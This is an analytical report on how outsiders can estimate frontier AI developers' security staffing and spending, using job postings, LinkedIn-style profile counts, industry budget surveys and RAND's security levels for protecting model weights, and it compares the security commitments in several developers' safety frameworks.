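*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) is the best-known study of these postings. It was published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, and covers open roles at the leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Denain and Hutcheson collected the data in early March and published their findings on 24 March.

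The main finding was that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's. The postings also revealed some product plans. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to work on the camera of a battery-powered portable product, and 21 for designing its own chips.

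Denain and Hutcheson did not explain how they sorted the jobs or give a figure for security. Their article uses the word "security" only in the phrase "national security", to describe three sales jobs aimed at government customers. Sales and research together account for 43% of Anthropic's openings and 35% of OpenAI's, so the security jobs are among the remaining 57% and 65%.

Job postings show the roles a company is trying to fill, not the staff it has. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. A single listing might lead to one hire, ten, or none.

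Companies also don't advertise jobs for work that they leave to others. Google DeepMind's postings revealed little about sales because Google's existing sales force sells its models. The postings would also leave out the security work that Google does for DeepMind. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label training data, while the other three companies had no dedicated roles of this kind. Denain and Hutcheson think the others mostly outsource this work or hire for it less visibly. A developer that hires its guards through a contractor would also have no openings for guards.

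Epoch AI published a similar study of Chinese developers in June. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covered DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), ByteDance and Alibaba, but it did not report on security jobs either. Wu, Denain and Ho cautioned that the AI teams at ByteDance and Alibaba might leave sales and marketing to their parent companies. The same could be true of security. DeepSeek had only 47 postings, so even a careful count of its security openings would probably find just a few.

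The Chinese study explains some of its counting rules, and one of them changes a result considerably. The Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 years at the American ones. When Wu and colleagues used only postings that stated a number, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years. A count of security jobs needs similar rules, and different rules could easily double the total.

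### Counting security openings

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's careers page, *Join our team*, listed what looks like a block of 24 security jobs, three of them in IT. The list is alphabetical within each department, so it is fairly clear where the block starts and ends, even without headings.

Nine of the 24 titles in the security block don't contain the word "security", including Insider Risk Investigator and Crisis Management Specialist. Nine titles elsewhere on the page do contain it, if "cybersecurity" counts. Two of these are for managers of security projects, but three are among the sales jobs, and the rest include a research job and a product job. A keyword search would therefore also find 24 jobs, but only 15 of them would be in the security block.

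Including safeguards jobs would change the total much more. In July, Axios reported 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models. Adding those to the 24 openings counted in April would more than double the total.

Duplicate postings also make jobs hard to count. OpenAI posted *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products*, a job attacking the company's own products to find their weaknesses, at two web addresses. The two postings list the same cities in a different order. A program that counts addresses would find two jobs, but the advertisements don't show whether there are two vacancies or one.

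Job titles can also make companies look more different than they are. *Forward Deployed Engineer* is one title for someone who helps customers put AI to use. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter analysis, found 25 openings with this title at OpenAI and 2 at Anthropic. Denain and Hutcheson grouped all jobs that help customers adopt AI, whatever their titles, and found that they made up 17% of openings at OpenAI and 11% at Anthropic.

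Reading full job descriptions is more reliable than searching titles, and researchers have published methods for doing it on a large scale. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes one. Experts labelled some postings by hand, and the researchers used these to train a program to sort the rest and to check its results. The 56,000 American postings included some chosen at random and some chosen because they mentioned AI, to give the program enough examples of both AI and non-AI jobs.

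At least one study of AI job postings has a category for information security. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* sorted jobs by the skills they required and found that 45 of 229 postings at universities and colleges (about 20%) required information security skills. However, 32 of those 45 also required research skills. An analyst who assigned each job to a single category could have put most of the 45 under research and reported a much smaller number for security.

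### From openings to team size

Suppose an analyst has settled on a number of security openings and wants to know how large the team is. A team hires people to grow and to replace those who leave. If it has N members, grows at a yearly rate g and loses a fraction a of its members each year, it makes N × (g + a) hires a year. If each job takes t years to fill, the number of openings at any moment, V, is about t × N × (g + a). Rearranging gives an estimate of the team's size:

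N ≈ V / (t × (g + a))

A team of 100 that grows by 50% a year and loses 10% of its staff makes 60 hires a year. If each job takes three months to fill, about 15 are open at any time.

The table shows what 20 openings would imply under three sets of assumptions, all of them plausible for a fast-growing technology company.

| Time to fill a job (t) | Yearly growth (g) | Yearly attrition (a) | Estimated team size |
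|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (0.25) | 100% (1.0) | 15% (0.15) | 70 |
| 3 months (0.25) | 50% (0.5) | 10% (0.10) | 133 |
| 6 months (0.5) | 100% (1.0) | 15% (0.15) | 35 |

The largest estimate of team size is nearly four times the smallest, although both use the same postings. A slower-growing team has to be larger to need 20 new people. If jobs take longer to fill, old vacancies pile up, so a smaller team can have the same number of openings.

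The formula also assumes that each posting leads to exactly one hire. If each leads to three on average, every estimate in the table triples. Other assumptions are that the company advertises every job, eventually fills it and then removes the posting, and that it hires at a fairly steady rate. Anthropic's transfers of product engineers in spring 2026 broke the assumption that every job is advertised, because internal moves don't require a public posting.

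The time to fill a job is hard to observe. In June 2026, *OpenAI · Security Engineer*, a page on the job board Fast AI Jobs, listed nine open security engineering jobs at OpenAI, some dated between July and November 2025. The oldest, *Security Engineer, Agent Security*, had been open for about 11 months if its date is when OpenAI first posted it.

If t is 11 months, growth is 100% and attrition is 15%, 20 openings would imply a team of only 19 people. More likely, some old postings are permanent advertisements through which the company keeps hiring. A snapshot of postings also exaggerates the typical wait, because a job open for a year is 12 times as likely to appear in it as one open for a month.

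Growth figures are easier to find for a whole company than for its security team. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At a steady pace, that is growth of about 8.6% a month. The formula compares openings with the team's size on the day of the count, so g should be 12 times the monthly rate, or about 1.0. The full-year growth of 169% would be too high because it includes compounding.

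Attrition is less certain. In August 2025 Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reported an estimate by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for every one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI. A team growing 100% a year with 15% attrition would make 7.7 hires for every departure (1.15/0.15), far more than SignalFire found. Anthropic would have had to lose about 60% of its engineers every year to match SignalFire's ratio at that growth rate, which is hard to believe. SignalFire may have been measuring a longer or slower period. If its ratio applied to a security team with 15% attrition, the team would grow only about 25% a year, and 20 openings would imply roughly 200 people.

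Applying the formula to Anthropic's 24 listings in April 2026 gives about 83 people, assuming three months to fill a job, growth of 100% and attrition of 15%. If the company grew steadily, it had about 3,400 employees that month, so 83 people would be about 2.4% of them. Anthropic previously expected 5 to 10%, which would be 170 to 340 people.

Each listing would have to produce two to four hires to close that gap. Alternatively, the security team could be growing much more slowly than the company, or many of the people in the 5 to 10% could be security-adjacent staff whom Anthropic hires through other departments. The share may also really have been lower. The postings can't show which explanation is right.

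A newer difficulty is that AI can reduce hiring without changing the size of a team. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Companies reviewed their GitHub contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed, so some had a convenient chance to adopt it earlier than others, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Among companies that adopted it because of such a review, technical hiring was 29% lower after a year, but the number of technical staff had not changed measurably. The study counts people who secure software as technical staff but doesn't report on them separately.

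If a security team's openings fell by the same 29%, from 20 to about 14, an analyst still using the first row's assumptions would lower the headcount estimate from 70 to 49, even if no one had left the team.

### Counting people from their profiles

An analyst who counts professional profiles doesn't have to guess how fast a company hires. The analyst first collects every profile that names the company as the current employer, then removes duplicates and people who have left. The analyst then sorts the remaining people by job title, ideally reading the full profile where the title is vague. Finally, the analyst has to correct for employees who have no profile or don't name their employer.

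Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and the search finds 4,600 profiles. Of these, 500 belong to people who have left and 100 are duplicates, which leaves 4,000, or 80% of the workforce. If 160 of them work in security, dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate of 200 security staff. But the estimate assumes that security staff are as likely as their colleagues to have a profile that names the company. If only half of security staff do, the true number is 320.

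Security staff have good reason to be less visible online than other employees, because an attacker who knows who manages a company's passwords also knows whom to trick or bribe. Some employers discourage all their staff from listing where they work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says the AI startup Safe Superintelligence discourages its employees from naming it on LinkedIn, so a count of LinkedIn profiles will understate its headcount.

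Like safety researchers, security staff are easy to miss when they have general titles such as "member of technical staff". Contractors can make the count too low or too high. A guard at a data centre will probably list the guard company as their employer, while a security consultant on a six-month contract might list the AI developer.

Out-of-date profiles push the count up, since people who leave a job don't always update them promptly. Titles that mention security but belong to other work also push it up. A keyword search may count a salesperson who specialises in national security customers, or a safeguards researcher who studies how hackers misuse models, as a security employee.

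Programs that read whole profiles avoid some of these mistakes, but small error rates matter a lot when security staff are a small part of the company. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used LinkedIn profiles to look for machine-learning researchers at consulting firms. Two people independently rated 585 profiles by hand, and the team tested keyword filters and AI models against those ratings. The final method correctly classified 79% of the machine-learning researchers and 92.6% of everyone else.

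If a method for finding security staff were equally accurate, then at a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them in security, it would find about 40 of the 50. It would also wrongly include 7.4% of the other 950, or about 70 people. The total would be about 110, more than twice the true number.

If the error rates are known exactly, the analyst can correct for this. Among 1,000 people, a 7.4% false-alarm rate would produce 74 false alarms even if nobody worked in security. Subtracting 74 from the 110 people flagged leaves 36, and dividing by 0.716 (0.79 − 0.074) gives the correct answer of 50. If the analyst instead assumed a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is 2.4 percentage points too low, the same calculation would give 81, an overestimate of more than 60%.

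A method's error rates can also differ greatly between kinds of company. When Schons and colleagues tried their method on Anthropic, which they took to have 2,000 employees, they got an estimate of only 9 machine-learning researchers, with a range of 1 to 26, which they called implausibly low. They had designed the method for consulting firms, where such researchers are rare, and for Anthropic they had only keyword searches, without an AI model's reading of each profile. A method tested on banks' security teams could fail in the same way at an AI developer.

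### Checks against known totals

Profile counts work better for comparing whole companies. Raymond and Dillon checked their staff numbers, which came from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, against the totals in companies' annual reports. The correlation was 0.756, where 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers rose and fell perfectly together. That is good enough to tell large companies from small ones across thousands of firms, but the count for an individual company can still be far off. The correlation would also be 1 if every profile count were exactly half the true number, so it can't reveal an error that affects every company equally.

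*Monitoring Gender Gaps via LinkedIn Advertising Estimates* (2023) compared LinkedIn's figures for Italy with official employment statistics and found that they captured the main patterns reliably, although people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out among millions of workers, but this is less likely in a team of 100, where ten missing profiles lower the count by a tenth.

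None of these studies checked a count of security staff against a company's own list.

Even a private company's total headcount can be uncertain. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found that market research firms often give higher numbers than the media reports Epoch AI uses, and the firms don't publish their methods. In *AI companies*, Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent staff but warns that the data may be inconsistent. For Google, it uses Google DeepMind's headcount, which can leave out the kind of support staff that OpenAI would count as its own employees. Dividing a count of security staff by one of these totals combines the errors in both numbers.

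### What postings show well

Job postings are much better evidence of what kinds of security work a company has begun to do. By mid-2025, OpenAI was advertising for an agent security engineer to secure AI systems that act on their own. In April 2026, Anthropic listed one opening in hardware security and another to lead physical security at its North American data centres. Six months later it added data-centre physical security to its public roadmap, so the posting gave outsiders an earlier sign of the change.

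Postings also show how experienced a company wants its new staff to be. OpenAI wanted a "Principal-level" engineer to attack its agent products, which suggests the job was for an expert. In *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*, Thinknum, a company that sells business data, looked at 451 OpenAI listings and found that OpenAI offered higher pay in its security and safety teams. The higher pay could mean that OpenAI gives these teams priority, that it was hiring more senior people, or that such people are scarce.

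Some postings mention government security clearances. The Western Journal's *Anthropic's Job Openings Reveal the AI Threats Coming Next*, an opinion article, describes an Anthropic job leading a team that looks for attempts to use the company's models to build weapons. An active Top Secret clearance is desirable, and the job pays up to $455,000 a year. This is safeguards work, but a similar preference in a security posting would suggest that a company was recruiting people who had worked with government secrets, perhaps to defend itself against foreign intelligence services.

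Changes over time are probably the most useful thing to measure, because many errors stay roughly constant if the analyst counts the same way every month. Anthropic's internal records support this. After Denain and Hutcheson found that sales jobs were a growing share of Anthropic's openings, the company published a study of its own workforce. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees had fallen from 61% to 56% of the total over a year, while sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. The postings correctly showed the direction of the change in staff but greatly exaggerated its size.

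The same study found that Anthropic had sharply reduced its postings for junior technical staff. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, but the junior share of all technical staff fell only from 21% to 14%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. New hires join a much larger group of employees, so a change in hiring changes the whole workforce slowly. For the same reason, a sudden rise in security postings would overstate how quickly the security team was growing relative to the rest of the company.

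Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists as last updated on 25 November 2026. The archive shows when each posting appeared and disappeared, so an analyst could measure how long security jobs stay open instead of assuming three or six months. An analyst could also check whether either company advertised more security jobs after the break-ins of July 2026. When a posting disappears, it is still unclear whether the company filled the job, cancelled it or posted it again under another title.

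## Spending surveys from other industries

Job postings and profiles don't show security budgets, so analysts sometimes estimate them from data on other industries. They take the share of spending or staff that a typical company devotes to security and apply it to an AI developer's published totals.

The most common ratio divides security spending by the budget for information technology (IT), which covers computers, software, networks and the people who run them. Other ratios divide security spending by revenue or by the number of employees, or count security staff per 100 employees. For example, a company with revenue of $1 billion, an IT budget of $70 million and 4,000 employees might have 20 security staff and spend $7 million on security. It would then spend 10% of its IT budget, 0.7% of its revenue and $1,750 per employee on security, and have 0.5 security staff per 100 employees.

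### The latest surveys

IANS and Artico Search publish some of the most detailed figures. Both have a commercial interest in security departments, since IANS sells advice to heads of security and Artico Search recruits them. They surveyed 587 security executives, 88% of them in the United States, between April and August 2025 for IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025). On average, security took 10.9% of their organizations' IT budgets and 0.69% of revenue.

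The executives reported their own figures, and IANS recruited many of them from the previous year's survey. IANS says that no outside party paid for or influenced the research, but both firms probably benefit when security departments grow, and so do the executives. Only 11% of the executives said they had enough staff, which may be true, but managers who want a larger budget also have a reason to report a shortage.

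The 2026 edition surveyed 500 American security executives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*. *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026) reports that budgets grew 5% on average, while the median company's budget did not grow. Press coverage does not seem to include new ratios of security spending to IT spending or revenue, so the 2025 ratios are the latest public ones in this series.

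*NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) comes from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which has no consulting or recruitment business to promote. It uses answers from 1,080 professionals at organisations in critical sectors, 83% of them large enterprises. In 2024, security made up 9% of IT budgets and 10.6% of IT staff. The average security budget was €6.9 million, more than four times the median of €1.5 million, because a few very large spenders pulled the average up.

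Gartner, a research company, keeps most of its benchmarks for paying clients. Its *Consult the Board* (2024) is based on answers from 23 people, according to the public summary. Avasant, another research company, sells figures per user, which are close to figures per employee. Its benchmarks leave out the current year's capital spending, according to its *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget*, while ENISA's include it. There seems to be no reliable public figure for security spending per employee.

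Smaller surveys also put security at roughly a tenth of IT spending, but with a wide range. Most of the 503 Canadian decision-makers in CityNews' *Canadian firms say cybersecurity budgets falling short as attacks grow* (2026) reported 5 to 15%. CityNews notes that a margin of error can't be calculated for the online survey because it didn't sample people at random. In India, Financial Express' *Firms brace for wider AI cyber risks, likely to raise spending* gives 8 to 10% for organisations in general and 10 to 15% for banking, insurance and healthcare. The executives it quotes work for companies that sell security products and services.

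Averages from the same survey may not be consistent with each other. More than 200 heads of security at retail and hospitality companies took part in a survey by their industry's security association and IANS, according to Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk*. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026) reports that IT averaged 3.9% of revenue, and security averaged 5.8% of the IT budget and 0.75% of revenue. A single company that spent 3.9% of its revenue on IT and 5.8% of its IT budget on security would spend 0.23% of its revenue on security, less than a third of the reported average. Perhaps a few companies with unusually high security spending raised one average more than the others, or different people answered different questions.

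### Applying the ratios to Anthropic

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Suppose a typical company spends 10% of its IT budget, or 0.7% of its revenue, on security. If all of this computing and infrastructure spending counts as IT, Anthropic's benchmark for the half-year based on IT spending is $895 million (10% × $8.95 billion). The benchmark based on revenue is $114 million (0.7% × $16.29 billion). The first figure is nearly eight times the second.

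The two rates produce the same estimate only for a company whose IT budget is 7% of its revenue, like the 4,000-employee company above. Anthropic's computing bill was 55% of its revenue, about 7.9 times that share, which accounts for the whole gap between the two estimates. With current survey rates, the gap is slightly larger, at 8.7 times using IANS's two averages. The table also includes two much lower benchmarks.

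| Benchmark | Calculation | Security spending for the half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of IT, IANS 2025 | 10.9% × $8.95 billion | $976 million |
| Share of IT, round rate | 10% × $8.95 billion | $895 million |
| Share of IT, ENISA | 9% × $8.95 billion | $806 million |
| Share of revenue, round rate | 0.7% × $16.29 billion | $114 million |
| Share of revenue, IANS 2025 | 0.69% × $16.29 billion | $112 million |
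| Budget at the largest companies, IANS 2026 | $30 million ÷ 2 | More than $15 million |
| Per employee, invented rate | 5,300 × $2,000 ÷ 2 | $5.3 million |

*AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports IANS figures for annual security budgets, which ranged from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those with over $10 billion. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue, but about 0.3% for one with $10 billion that spends $30 million. Large companies therefore seem to spend a smaller share, so applying the overall average of 0.69% to a company of Anthropic's size probably overstates what its peers spend.

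The choice of benchmark depends most on whether computing counts as IT. Philippou and colleagues asked organisations for an IT budget that included the capital and running costs of hardware as well as outsourcing, which seems to cover rented AI chips. Gartner (2026) also counts data-centre systems and rented infrastructure in its $6.37 trillion forecast for worldwide IT spending. Under either definition, the higher benchmark is correct.

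But most companies in these surveys use IT to support some other business, such as selling insurance or running trains. For an AI developer, computing is a main input, as electricity is for an aluminium smelter, and a smelter wouldn't set its security budget at a tenth of its electricity bill. A developer that doubles its number of chips needs more guards and monitoring, but not twice as many people to manage logins or review code. The bill for rented computing also includes some security by the cloud provider.

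Ordinary companies are starting to have the same problem. Security's share of IT spending in the IANS survey rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, then fell to 10.9% in 2025, although security budgets were still growing. IANS attributed the fall partly to spending on AI and cloud infrastructure. Its *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) reports the same among 355 heads of security at companies with revenue above $1 billion. If computing made up most of these companies' IT budgets, as it does at Anthropic, security's share might be far below 10%.

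Leaving computing out produces an implausibly low figure. If Anthropic spends $20,000 a year per employee on laptops, office software and networks, 10% of that is $2,000 per employee, the invented rate in the last row of the table. The resulting $5.3 million would pay for about 11 security staff for six months at $1 million a year each, with nothing left for software.

Revenue is a poor base for a benchmark because it changes much faster than a security team can. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. A benchmark of 0.7% of revenue would rise from $33 million to $81 million to $119 million a quarter, but the company did not become 3.6 times harder to defend between March and September. A new developer with a powerful model and no customers would have a benchmark of zero, even though a thief could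 want its weights just as much.

The revenue benchmark also looks too low to pay for the security team that Anthropic once expected to need, which was 5 to 10% of its employees. The low end of that range is 265 people. At $1 million a year each, they would cost $132 million for the half-year, more than the benchmark's entire $112 million. Non-staff spending would add to the total, since staff took only 37% of the average security budget in the 2026 IANS survey.

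Staff ratios are also hard to apply. ENISA's figure of 10.6% is security staff as a share of IT staff, so the benchmark depends on who counts as IT staff at an AI developer. If only the people who run office systems count, and they are 5% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, the benchmark is 28 security staff. If all technical employees count, which Anthropic's study puts at 56% of the workforce, it is about 315. The larger number falls within Anthropic's old range, but only because it uses a broad definition of IT staff.

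AI also makes the survey figures less complete. Hinton reports that 38% of organisations pay for AI from IT, data or innovation budgets instead of the security budget. An AI developer that runs security monitors on its own chips could leave a much larger cost out of its security budget.

### Choosing a comparison industry

A narrower comparison should be fairer than an average across all industries, which includes schools and hotels. The best comparison would be with an industry whose most valuable asset is also a secret that a thief can copy, and whose attackers include foreign intelligence services.

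Banks have the best public data on security spending. JPMorgan, for example, reported spending nearly $600 million a year in 2019. But banks are an imperfect comparison for AI developers, because they spend mostly to stop criminals who want money and can reverse some thefts, while a developer can't reverse the theft of its weights. Finance's small share of cyber incidents is a weaker reason to doubt the comparison. The sector accounted for only 5.6% of the 8,257 incidents in ENISA's latest threat report, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). That count is a poor measure of danger, because just over half of all the incidents were attempts to overwhelm a website with traffic.

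Cloud companies' costs are the most similar to those of AI developers. They spend heavily on data centres, expect attacks by states and already hold many developers' model weights. But neither Microsoft nor Amazon publishes a security spending ratio, and any such ratio would also include the security work they do for all their other customers.

Defence contractors and chip makers are closer to frontier AI companies in the attackers they face. CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*, a Romanian summary of the same threat report, says that groups linked to Russia concentrated on public administration, defence and energy, while those linked to China concentrated on telecoms, shipping, semiconductors and manufacturing. Espionage made up only 6.3% of incidents, but ENISA considers it a significant strategic threat in the medium and long term.

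A defence contractor's security budget is hard to interpret because governments do part of the security work. They vet staff, set the rules for classified networks and may pay for some security through contract prices. An AI developer would have to do or buy most of this itself.

Chip makers are probably the fairest comparison for AI developers protecting model weights. Their designs and manufacturing methods took years and billions of dollars to develop, and a rival state would want them. But a thief who steals a chip design still needs one of the very few factories that can make the chip, while someone who steals model weights can run them on rented computers. An AI developer may therefore need to spend more than a chip maker to protect an equally valuable secret.

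There seem to be no public survey ratios for chip makers or defence contractors. An analyst who needs a figure today will probably have to use the banks' ratios, and should treat the result as a guide to protection against criminals.

### Is a rough benchmark better than none?

A rough benchmark can at least identify a company that spends almost nothing on security. If Anthropic had reported security spending of $3 million for the first half of 2026, it would have been below every row in the table, and no difference in definitions could have explained the gap. Boards also find comparisons easy to understand. IANS advises heads of security to cite spending by similar companies when they ask for money, and a security chief at an AI developer could do the same. Without a benchmark, the company might spend on security only what is left after buying chips.

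An average budget in another industry buys average protection, which is often poor. In a recent ENISA survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Attackers can exploit a newly published flaw within days, sometimes minutes. The survey also found that 43% of the providers had gone a full year without any security assessment. A developer that matched these companies' budgets would have no reason to think it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

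Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean better protection. In 2016, Gartner found that security averaged 5.6% of IT budgets but ranged from about 1% to 13%. FF News' *Gartner Says Many Organisations Falsely Equate IT Security Spending With Maturity* reported Gartner's warning that this ratio could be a misleading indicator of success. Some companies with low ratios may simply run their systems well.

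A benchmark is therefore more useful as a minimum than as a target. A developer that falls below every plausible benchmark should have to explain why, but one that meets them all may still be far from safe. The cost of withstanding attacks by a state depends on the state and on what the company has to protect, and much of that cost is the same whatever the company's revenue. Suppose adequate protection costs $1 billion a year. A developer with revenue of $30 billion would need to spend 3.3% of it, and one with $2 billion would need to spend half. At the IANS average of 0.69% of revenue, the first would spend $207 million and the second $14 million.

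## Security levels, audits and incidents

A benchmark from another industry can show that a developer spends very little on security, but not which attackers the developer could keep out. Security levels grade that ability. Higher levels take more work, so researchers also use them to guess how much a company invests in security, though they are much less reliable for this purpose.

### RAND's five levels

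RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and assigned most defences to the lowest level that requires them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the defences RAND lists |
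|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
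| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 must also have every defence from SL1 to SL3. Heavy spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent software security could still have its weights stolen if it forgot about a copy on a poorly guarded server.

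SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, and they differ largely in how much the state wants the weights. RAND describes SL4 attacks as operations that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 attacks as the handful it gives top priority. A developer may therefore need a higher level simply because its model has become more valuable.

A system that usually stops a certain kind of attacker may still fail against repeated attempts. If it defeats 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

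RAND wrote that its levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 defences would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether the same company had reached SL4.

Other groups are now trying to turn the levels into standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft for the highest level. It describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months. The agenda of a July NIST workshop (NIST, 2026)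 lists a talk on this work and another, by a RAND speaker, on SL3.

RAND's original levels cover only the theft or imitation of weights, but the draft by Thiergart and colleagues also covers tampering, and it protects valuable research as well as models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a separate five-level scale for research methods, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. A company could reach level 5 under one of these documents and fall short under another.

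### What Anthropic and other developers promise

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says the ASL-3 standard should make Anthropic highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights. The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

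The standard leaves out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that the models in question would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

ASL-3 also leaves out some employees. Anthropic promised controls against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request temporary access, counted as a sophisticated insider and was out of scope. RAND's SL3 treats insiders as one of the main threats, so it covers the employees best placed to steal the weights, whom ASL-3 excludes.

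This exclusion was new in version 2.2 of the policy. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change made the standard easier to meet without any extra security work. Anthropic made it just before it began applying the standard to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy but still uses the ASL-3 protections. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in October 2026, Anthropic promised to keep them at least as rigorous as they were, but warned that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The promise is now more about maintaining defences, which Anthropic controls, than about which attackers they will stop.

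Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Its 2025 framework recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. But Nevo, who led RAND's original study, points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 would not stop a criminal syndicate or an insider.

OpenAI's framework divides dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and the more dangerous Critical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found detailed security measures for High models but not for Critical ones. Nevo sees no commitment to any concrete security measure in the same framework, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. The disagreement is probably about whether a list of possible safeguards counts as a commitment.

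Meta promises to limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Among Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one, so they had no stated level to compare.

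### From a level to a budget

Security levels might serve as a proxy for investment because, as RAND observes, cost and effort rise significantly with each level. An outsider might conclude that a company that says it will reach SL4 has to spend much more than one aiming for SL2.

One weakness is that a framework describes what a company intends to do, often for a model that doesn't exist yet. Google DeepMind could recommend SL4 for a future model without having spent anything on reaching it. A company could also have reached SL3 years ago and never mentioned it.

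Even a confirmed level doesn't determine the cost, because a company can reach it in different ways. For example, RAND's SL3 includes ongoing manual monitoring of sensitive interactions with the weights. If a company lets 500 people work with the weights, each person has 40 such interactions a week, and an analyst needs five minutes to check each one, the 20,000 weekly checks would require about 42 full-time analysts. At the same rates, a company that gives only 30 people this access would need two or three.

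The second company has a much smaller security team and is arguably safer. But its other researchers must work through a restricted interface or ask one of the 30 for help, and that extra work is counted in the research budget, if it is counted at all. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

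A company that rents its data centres can reach the same security level with fewer security staff than one that owns them, because the cloud provider employs the guards.

Spending doesn't reliably indicate a company's security level either. A company can spend heavily for a year on a new chip design or an isolated building and still have the same rating because the work is unfinished. Some spending only maintains a company's level as attackers improve. For example, an SL3 company in 2026 has to stop criminals who have much better AI than they had in 2024.

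### Published cost estimates

Few people have published staffing or spending figures for any security level. RAND's summaries of SL1 to SL4 include a category for the security team but give no headcounts. At SL2, RAND calls for qualified staff to be available at all times. At SL3 it calls for "general increased capacity", and at SL4 for more experience with state attackers and the ability to find unknown software flaws.

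The closest thing to a staffing estimate for SL3 is Anthropic's old expectation that ASL-3 security would require 5 to 10% of employees. There doesn't seem to be any published estimate for SL4.

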